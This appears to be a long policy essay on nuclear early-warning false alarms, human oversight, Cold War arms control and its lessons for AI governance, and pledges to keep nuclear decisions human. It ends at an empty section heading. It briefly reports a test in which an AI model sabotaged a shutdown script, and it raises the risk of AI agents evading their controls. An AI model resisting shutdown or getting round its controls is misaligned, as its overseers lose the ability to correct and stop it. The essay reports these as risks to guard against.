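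Investigators traced both alarms to a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of outgoing messages. GAO also blamed the lack of software checks on those messages. NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

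The most famous story about these alarms has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

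### Petrov's decision

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less evidence than the Americans. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was running an early-warning post in a bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

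The Soviet satellites reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* recounts that Petrov and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds, and that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, Petrov judged it false, largely on a guess.

He had some grounds for the guess. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) reports that he thought five missiles too few for a first strike, distrusted the satellites, and knew that ground radars had detected nothing. The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. Soviet ground radars could not detect an American missile until it rose above the horizon, well into its flight, so they would have shown nothing in the first five minutes even if the attack had been real. The satellites most likely mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds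 for rocket flames.

Petrov's job was to assess warnings and report them, and he had no authority to launch weapons. No one knows what his superiors would have done with a different report, since Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented (National Security Archive, 2019). The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war therefore cannot be shown to be true.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

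Petrov was right to consider whether an attack was plausible as well as whether the equipment was reliable. If attacks are much rarer than false alarms, nearly every alarm will be false, even if the system detects nearly every attack and seldom sounds without one.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000 in a quiet period and 1 in 100 in a crisis. The table shows what would happen over ten million quiet days and ten million crisis days.

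| | Quiet period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an attack | 100 | 100,000 |
| Alarms on those days | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms on other days | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 91% |

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real as sa / (sa + f(1 − a)). Here a is the probability assigned to an attack before the alarm, s is the share of attacks detected, and f is the false-alarm rate.

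An officer who dismisses an alarm in a quiet year may therefore be right to take the same alarm seriously in a crisis. But this depends on the chance of attack, which nobody can measure. If that chance were really 1 in 1,000 in the crisis, the alarm would be real only half the time. An officer who is frightened, or whose superiors keep saying that war is imminent, can easily overestimate the chance of attack by a factor of ten.

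Better evidence helps more than refining that estimate. Suppose a second sensor is as accurate as the first and fails independently of it. If it gives no alarm in the crisis when missiles should be within its range, the chance of an attack falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it also gives an alarm in a quiet period, the chance rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. This is why it was so valuable in 1979 and 1980 that the satellites and radars detected no missiles.

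The real false-alarm rate was higher than the one in the illustration. American officers held at least four threat assessment conferences over false alarms in the 18 months to June 1980, or roughly one every 140 days.

### What locks and two-person rules control

Two-person rules and electronic locks guard against a different danger, the unauthorised launch of a weapon. Under a two-person rule, nobody may handle a nuclear weapon or carry out a launch order alone. In an American missile control centre, two officers had to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. Electronic locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code that higher commanders hold. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting them to weapons based in Europe.

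These measures can stop a rogue officer or a thief, but not a president who believed a false alarm, because the launch crews would receive a genuine order with valid codes. The separate sensors, the conferences and the practice of taking reversible steps first protected against that mistake. A bomber crew can shut down its engines, and even a bomber in flight can turn back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. SAC could therefore prepare its bombers on weak evidence and leave the irreversible decision until later. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the officers who judge whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it.

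Even reversible steps can alarm a rival. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked a defence official whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one. He would not rule it out, and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

### How launch on warning shortens decision time

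Launch on warning, the practice that worried Schmidt in 2021, is meant to save land-based missiles from destruction in their silos, but it takes away much of the time these checks need. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive. A 1975 study by the research institute RAND found that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Those seven minutes, plus six for a conference as fast as the one in November 1979, would leave 17. In that time officers would also have to detect the launch, reach the president, brief him and transmit his order, leaving much less time for thought. Brzezinski assumed that Carter would have three to seven minutes. Missiles launched from submarines close to the coast could leave no time for a decision.

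Launching on warning also forces leaders to decide before the best evidence arrives. They would know for certain that an attack was real only once warheads landed, and until then they have only the sensors and the people who interpret them.

Brown had argued in 1970 that the option would make a Soviet attack on American missile fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" prospect. As defence secretary, he supported adding it to the nuclear war plan under the name "launch under attack". President Reagan's directive on nuclear policy kept it as a possibility so that Soviet planners would be uncertain how the United States would respond. On this view, that uncertainty was enough for deterrence. But to keep the option credible, the United States had to hold missiles and crews ready to launch within minutes, which made a mistaken launch possible.

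Odom objected to launch on warning in 1979 because the warning systems were not good enough and the missiles would strike empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official who was usually hawkish about the Soviet Union, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. A critique from within the Carter administration conceded that a president could decide in a few minutes, but said that policy should not require him to. Wright adds that if the United States had lost every land-based missile in 2015, it would still have had 1,050 warheads on submarines. He doubts that an attacker would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. This argument is strong as long as submarines stay hidden. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the posture but left it in place.

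### Did oversight work, or was it luck?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that designers cannot foresee and that are also "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

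Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents were rarer than Perrow's theory would suggest. They credited backup systems, constant training, a habit of learning from errors and leaders who put safety first. Their view became known as high-reliability theory. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided mostly with Perrow.

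The false alarms offer some support to the high-reliability school. Backup sensors exposed the errors, trained officers compared what they saw, and NORAD, which had launched fighters in November 1979, did not do so in June 1980. Brown told Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war.

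Perrow's theory better explains where the alarms came from. Both American failures began with safety measures. The November alarm came from testing the computers, and the June alarms came from messages meant to confirm that the warning lines worked. Sagan's account of learning is also hard to dismiss. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* summarises his argument that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the organisation. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring, and that NORAD's computers did not process data in the same way as those of other commands.

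Sagan also argued that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The first possibility was realistic. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands during training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that one missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, officers could not have relied on the sensors showing nothing. The evidence that a crisis would have made the alarms more dangerous is more mixed, because officers still held back during the June alarms, which came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

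The record is too short to show that oversight was reliable. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, counted seven false alarms between 1960 and early 1978, and GAO lists five more by June 1980. Twelve alarms without a launch are statistically compatible with about a one-in-five chance of a launch per alarm. Officers rejected most of these warnings on good evidence, which justifies more confidence than the count alone. But none of the twelve tested what officers would do if both kinds of sensor were wrong at once.

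Oversight can also fail when officers dismiss a real warning. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had rejected the June data, and asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that followed a false one. Officers who have dismissed every alarm in their careers may be slow to accept a real one, and an enemy could exploit that by sending false data first.

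The American alarms are best described as cases where human oversight worked on fairly easy problems, and it was partly luck that they were easy. Petrov's case depended more on luck, because he had to guess and another officer might have guessed differently.

### If the warning came from a learned model

None of these warning systems learned from data. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the worry that an AI system's opacity would leave people unsure whether its assessment was correct. The older systems were not fully transparent either. Nobody could reproduce the November failure, and Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again. But investigators could still explain how a faulty chip would put 2s in a message, and they could change the message to keep this from happening again.

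If engineers had kept the data that led to a learned model's error, they could replay them and might reproduce the error more easily than NORAD did. The error would be harder to explain, since there may be no single faulty part to replace. Engineers could retrain the model on that case, but they would not know which similar cases would still cause errors.

A model's mistakes might also be harder to spot at the time. Officers distrusted the June data partly because the numbers made no sense. A model trained on realistic attacks could turn a misleading signal into a coherent picture of an attack, like the one the test scenario produced in November 1979. Officers would then depend almost entirely on other sensors.

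Those sensors help only if they fail independently. If one model combines satellite and radar data into a single verdict, officers cannot see when the two disagree. Using a separate model for each sensor is safer, but both would have to learn from simulated attacks or test launches, because no one has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. If they learn from the same simulations, they may make the same mistakes. In the illustration above, two independent alarms in a quiet period mean a 91 per cent chance of attack. If the two models always make the same mistakes, the second alarm adds no information and the chance is still 1 per cent, but an officer who believed the models were independent would put it at 91 per cent.

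## Cold War arms control as a model for AI

A false alarm in either the American or the Soviet warning system endangered both countries, so each had a reason to help the other prevent one. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin based a theory of arms control on such shared dangers. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes their three aims for arms control: avoiding a war that neither side wants, limiting the violence of a war that happens anyway, and reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition. Disarmament was not one of these aims, and *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal Operations Research, notes that by some measures arms control may not reduce the level of armament at all.

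### Agreements between enemies

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, explained why rivals could share these aims. When striking first gives a large advantage, both sides are tempted to fire if they are in doubt, so both gain if each gives up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack. This doesn't require trust, and Schelling thought agreement might be easier if both sides openly admitted their distrust. It need not require a treaty either. When he wrote, neither superpower had tested a nuclear weapon for some time, as far as anyone knew, because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. This lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

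In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, to help avoid an unwanted war. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the two capitals had taken hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had announced the withdrawal of his missiles over the radio to save time. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship.

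American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required crews to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and refrain from aiming weapons at the other side's ships in mock attacks. It did not require either navy to give up any ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also from 1972, limited each country's missile defences to two sites, later reduced to one. Missile defences are most useful to the country that attacks first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can shoot down 100. Against a full attack, 900 missiles still get through. But a country that strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles faces only 100 in return, and its defence can stop them all. Keeping defences small therefore made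 a first strike less tempting, and it saved each side the cost of building extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. It also meant that more people would die if war came anyway, so the treaty served two of Schelling and Halperin's aims but worked against the third.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were mainly about the cost and pace of the arms race. An agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years, and a treaty in 1979 set further limits, although the US Senate never ratified it. Each government used its own satellites to count the other's silos and submarines. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the 1972 agreement did not limit that number. Both countries then added thousands of warheads to their existing launchers. If negotiators on AI limit only what is easy to count, they should expect competition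 to move to things that are harder to count.

### What Kissinger and Allison took from this history

Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had written a well-known study of the Cuban missile crisis, applied these lessons to AI in 2023. Their main lesson is that the superpowers found common interests while still racing for superiority. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other states. Each also had reason to fear that a rogue officer or terrorist might seize a weapon in the other's territory, so the two governments discussed how they guarded their arsenals.

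Kissinger and Allison are less hopeful about grander proposals. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority if every other country agreed never to build any, but the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison see the same flaw in Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's call for a global governing body, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They claim that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use against it.

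A state can give up a weapon without waiting for its rivals, as the United States did in 1969 when President Nixon renounced biological weapons before the Soviet Union had done the same. But American officials doubted that the weapons were of much military use, and the Soviet Union later built a large secret programme in violation of the treaty that banned them. The example therefore gives only limited reason to hope that states will give up AI, which armed forces value highly.

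Kissinger and Allison concede three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. The first is that private companies develop AI, and they will give too little weight to national interests when they balance risks against rewards. Negotiation is harder because the negotiators do not own the technology, but governments can still give companies orders. According to Dodge and Hochberg, two critics of AI arms control, a letter from the US Commerce Department in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from public release.

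Another difference is that AI is digital. Kissinger and Allison write that nuclear weapons are tangible while "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual". They neglect that training the most capable models requires chips and data centres, which are physical and quite easy to see. They also argue that AI advances too quickly for negotiations that take decades, so governments must agree on restraints before they build AI into their security systems.

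They proposed that Presidents Biden and Xi discuss AI privately at a summit in November 2023, and that an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists prepare the next round. At home, they wanted rules requiring extreme-risk tests before release and continuous assessment of the computing power used in training. Eventually they wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The proposal is more modest than the 1946 plan, because the agency would inspect AI without owning it. Progress has been slower than they hoped, and three years later the two governments had got as far as a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

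### Where the comparison breaks down

The table extends Kissinger and Allison's comparison.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies, some of which supply armed forces |
| What others can count | Silos, submarines, bombers and, with inspections, warheads | Data centres and specialised chips, but not copies of a model |
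| What others can verify | The number and location of launchers, and radiation from a warhead | With cooperation, roughly how much computing went into a large training run, but very little about how a state uses the finished model |
| Civilian use | None for the weapon, though reactors use similar materials and skills | The same model can draft a contract and help to plan a cyberattack |
| Rate of change | New generations over years or decades | New models every few months |
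| Whether the object itself can behave unexpectedly | It can fail, or explode with more force than predicted | It can also pursue its task by means that nobody intended |

Nuclear weapons have surprised their makers. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misjudged how one ingredient would react. But scientists could explain the error and correct it in later designs. An AI agent might also look for a way around its controls, which a warhead in storage does not do.

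Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the risk of losing control as the main difference between an AI race and earlier arms races. A country in any arms race may fall behind or provoke a war. In an AI race, they argue, people might also lose control of the systems they are racing to build, and then even the leading country would lose. They are discussing AI far more capable than people, and nobody knows when or whether anyone will build it. However, a much less capable military system can also do something its owner did not want.

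Unexpected behaviour by AI systems makes arms control agreements more valuable, because each rival has reason to want the other's systems under control. It also makes agreements harder to keep, because a country could break one by accident. Lamberth and Scharre give an example from the Second World War in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. If an autonomous drone crossed an agreed line today, its owner might say truthfully that nobody had ordered it to, but the rival would have no easy way to check.

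### Whether to negotiate at all

Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian and Kissinger's biographer, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the United States and China should move quickly to détente based on AI arms control. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He wants the two countries to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He also wants American companies to agree not to release ever more advanced models to the public.

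Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet Union did not want to discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind and fears that the United States will attack first. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, yet it rejected an agreement that might have left it permanently inferior. Ferguson would reply that the United States is much less restrained now than it was under President Truman, so China has more to fear from waiting. He offers little direct evidence for this judgement about how Chinese leaders think.

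He gives the United States reasons to negotiate too. It cannot easily afford an arms race, because it already spends more on interest payments than on defence. China might also respond to American superiority by trying to take control of Taiwan, where a single company makes nearly all the most advanced chips. However, time is short for the agreement he has in mind. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, while diplomats took several years to negotiate the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968.

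Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree that China has a reason to want limits but conclude that the United States should refuse them. They argue that limits would slow the United States, which is ahead, while China caught up. They expect American courts to make American companies comply and the Chinese government to help its companies cheat, and they point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They would prefer that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

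The Soviet record only partly supports using arms control as a model for AI. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. The treaty did not prevent cheating, but it gave the United States a clear rule to cite when it complained. Cheating on an AI agreement would be much harder to detect from space, however, so the Soviet example may make AI agreements look more enforceable than they are.

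Dodge and Hochberg also call AI arms control a "category error", because AI is a general capability rather than a weapon that inspectors can count. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it. The argument is still reasonable against counting models, but it is less convincing against counting chips, since their own plan depends on tracking them. They describe smugglers who disguised where servers were going and Chinese organisations that sought to rent restricted chips through cloud services. If such evasion makes a treaty unworkable, it is also a serious problem for their export controls.

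Dodge and Hochberg also do not explain how speed would protect the United States from its own systems. They cite a laboratory test in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 when they had. They conclude from this that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", but still recommend moving as quickly as possible.

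### Which limits might last

Lamberth and Scharre compare historical arms control agreements and find that success depends on how much states want a limit and how feasible it is to keep one. This test is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole resembles nuclear weapons. States are most willing to give up weapons that seem horrible but are not especially useful. This is why many states have abandoned chemical weapons, while the more destructive nuclear ones remain. A limit is more feasible if its terms are clear, states can comply with it and check on each other, and only a few states have to agree.

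A ban on all military AI fails almost every part of this test because armed forces value AI, it has no agreed definition, and many countries would have to take part. A ban on one use does better. Lamberth and Scharre suggest, for instance, that states worried about swarms of small drones could prohibit all armed drones of that size, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, which avoided the need to find out which ones carried nuclear warheads.

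Narrow limits are hard to negotiate because, as Schelling noticed in 1960, a single measure tends to favour one side, whereas the advantages in a large package are more likely to cancel out. A limit on computing power would constrain the United States more because it has more advanced chips, while a limit on small drones would constrain China more because it dominates their manufacture. Each country might reject the limit that constrains it more, but both might accept the two together.

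In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue for restraint before governments deploy a technology. They helped to organise a conference at Pacific Grove, California, in April 2026 that brought together more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and weapons laboratories. Its secretariat then published seven principles, including meaningful human control over nuclear weapons use and a role for AI developers in managing risks in advance. A second conference is due in April 2027. Existing arms control institutions are weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

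Governments have good reason to restrict a weapon early, because they give up less when their forces do not yet depend on it. States have agreed in advance not to use blinding lasers or put nuclear weapons on the seabed. But a rule written early may not cover the way a weapon is later used. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915, the German army released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. The ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem because it applies to lasers specifically intended to blind people permanently, regardless of their technical design.

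An AI rule could do the same by prohibiting, for example, any system that can order a nuclear launch without a person's approval, whatever technology it uses. Such a rule would stay relevant as models changed, but a system's purpose is even harder for others to observe than its design. Shaw and colleagues say little about how anyone would enforce their principles, which for now depend on the goodwill of competing companies.

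### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the main alternative to negotiated limits in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a country close to building it would threaten every rival, because that country might either dominate them or lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded.

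Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a government would not try to build superintelligence alone because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Rivals could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, they could openly attack a data centre's power supply and finally bomb the data centre itself. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, regard the idea as a prominent example of military AI arms control, although it needs no signed agreement.

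The great advantage of deterrence is that it could restrain the leading country, which has the least reason to sign a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also believe that states already have the means to carry out the threats it depends on. They suggest that states make deterrence more stable by telling rivals in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

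Nuclear deterrence was most stable when each side could detect an attack, retaliate after any attack, and be confident that its response would do unacceptable damage. Sabotage does not meet these conditions well.

A country whose submarines are safe at sea can wait to retaliate until it is sure that it has been attacked. But a country that plans sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, because the threat is worthless after that. Sabotage is therefore more like a first strike than retaliation, and it brings back the pressure to act early that Schelling wanted arms control to remove.

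It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an ordinary commercial training run may look much like an attempt to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One government could attack a project that the other sincerely considered harmless.

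The damage from sabotage is also uncertain. Bombing a data centre does not destroy what its engineers know, and they may have stored copies of the model elsewhere. If p is the chance that a rival's project would give the rival a lasting advantage, q is the chance that sabotage would stop the project, and L is the loss that advantage would cause, then sabotage prevents an average loss of p × q × L. A government that weighs only these losses will attack if p × q × L exceeds the loss it expects from retaliation.

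Suppose a government sees a 0.2 probability (p) that a rival's AI project will cause it a loss (L) of 1,000 units, and a 0.5 probability (q) that sabotage would prevent that loss. Sabotage then prevents an average loss of 100, so it is worthwhile if retaliation would do less harm than that. If frightened officials put p at 0.8, the average loss prevented rises to 400 and they will risk a much larger war. If the rival spreads its chips over many protected sites, so that q falls to 0.1 while p stays at 0.2, sabotage prevents an average loss of only 20 and the threat of it is much weaker. Neither government can measure p or q, so each may misjudge what the other will do.

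The proposal also gives governments an incentive to hide their projects. Hidden submarines made nuclear deterrence more stable, but hiding a data centre makes sabotage less certain to succeed and rivals less sure how far a project has progressed. The superpowers agreed in the ABM Treaty to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. Deterrence by sabotage would require AI developers to stay vulnerable too, although they have strong commercial reasons to protect their data centres.

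In 2025, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford doubted that states could see a rival's project clearly enough, or damage it badly enough, for the threat to work. The same year, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND criticised the comparison with mutual assured destruction and warned that attacks on AI projects could escalate. An uncertain threat can still deter, and a government might well hesitate to spend billions on a project that a rival could wreck. But deterrence by sabotage looks more like a description of a dangerous situation than a way out of it. Even if it worked, it would apply only to building superintelligence, and armed forces could keep using the unpredictable systems they already have.

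### What verification could show

A treaty and a threat of sabotage both depend on knowing what a rival is doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the negotiations over a nuclear test ban to show that technology alone cannot decide how much knowledge is enough. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven. Each government's number depended on how much uncertainty it could accept, which the instruments could not determine. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

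Later nuclear inspections could rely on physical measurements. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, as recounted by Fujimoto and Benz, who know of no comparable measurement that would show whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

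The nearest substitute is to monitor the computing used for training. Suppose, for illustration, that states agree to declare every training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and that one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A single chip would need more than 30,000 years to reach the limit, while 100,000 chips would need about 116 days. Exceeding it would therefore require a huge number of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a small city. Satellites could find the buildings, chip sales would give a rough idea of what was inside, and operators could hand over logs of chip use. In principle, the chips could also produce cryptographic evidence of their use without revealing training details.

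Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would give each other advance notice of large training runs. He thinks it plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, since the leader would otherwise prefer to keep its progress secret. Inspectors would also have to discover a prohibited run before engineers copy the finished model, because after that they can only report the violation.

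A country could also evade the limit by dividing a run between several companies or countries. Better methods would weaken the limit even if every country complied. Lamberth and Scharre cite research on one image-recognition task, where the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that rate applied to the models covered by an agreement, developers could match a run at the original limit with one-sixteenth of the computing after three years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and more companies and research groups would come under it each time.

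Closer monitoring reveals more secrets. The records that show whether a run stayed below the limit may also reveal which data centres do military work or how quickly a country could expand its computing. Daley describes a cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. He proposes designing monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond compliance, and testing it jointly before governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

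None of this would reveal much about how an officer uses AI in a command post. A model that took 100,000 chips to train might run on a few dozen, which nobody would notice among a country's other computers. Monitoring its training cannot reveal whether officers later use the model to translate radio messages or to recommend targets. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rival probably could not see whether a country was following limits on AI in nuclear command and control.

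Inspectors inside the command post would learn more, but governments are unlikely to welcome them and could change the software as soon as they left. Devices that reported every change would solve that problem, but if a government updated its systems on the eve of a conflict, a rival could take the alert as a sign of cheating or preparation for war. Even an honest inspection might show only that an officer has to press a button before anything happens, not whether the officer could refuse in practice.

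The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement are better precedents for AI than SALT, since neither depended on counting weapons. Lamberth and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous ships. Other crews could watch these ships for dangerous manoeuvres, whatever software was steering them. Rivals cannot watch the officers inside a command post in the same way, so they would largely have to trust a government's promise to keep people in charge there.

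## Pledges to keep nuclear decisions in human hands

Since 2022, the United States, Britain, France and China have each promised in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in how much of a nuclear decision they cover, and none defines what a person must know or do to be in control.

### From the 2022 statements to the UN resolution

Eric Schmidt contributed to the American promise by chairing the national commission on AI, which in 2021 recommended restricting AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, suggested that the government make a public commitment. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI make such decisions. He thinks they accepted the sentence stating the commitment partly because they had more important things to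 argue about.

In June 2022, Britain promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. In a July paper for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in his article for the Arms Control Association that the July paper does not mention AI. In October, the United States published its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public account of American nuclear policy. In it, the country promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start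 or stop using nuclear weapons.

American diplomats then spent about two years seeking a similar commitment from China. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese version added "instead of AI". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control for Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, since the two governments had only put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he still regards it as a success. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) does not include Russia in its list of committed states.

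Congress has done less than the executive. AI Frontiers cites a section of the defence authorisation act for 2025 that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. As of November 2026, when Frudd (2026) wrote *Bessent*, Congress had also not passed two Senate bills from that June on human judgement and accountability in military AI.

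On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until they eliminate nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The nine votes against came from the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), no nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution, so China must have abstained.

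Three governments voted against a demand for something they had already promised, but their votes are weak evidence that any of them wants to put machines in charge of nuclear decisions. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, links the votes to these states' unease about anyone regulating their use of nuclear weapons. They may also have objected to the wording. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the official text, opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for governments that rely on deterrence. It also covers whole communications systems, and a government that endorsed it would have less freedom to decide what its own promise meant.

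### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

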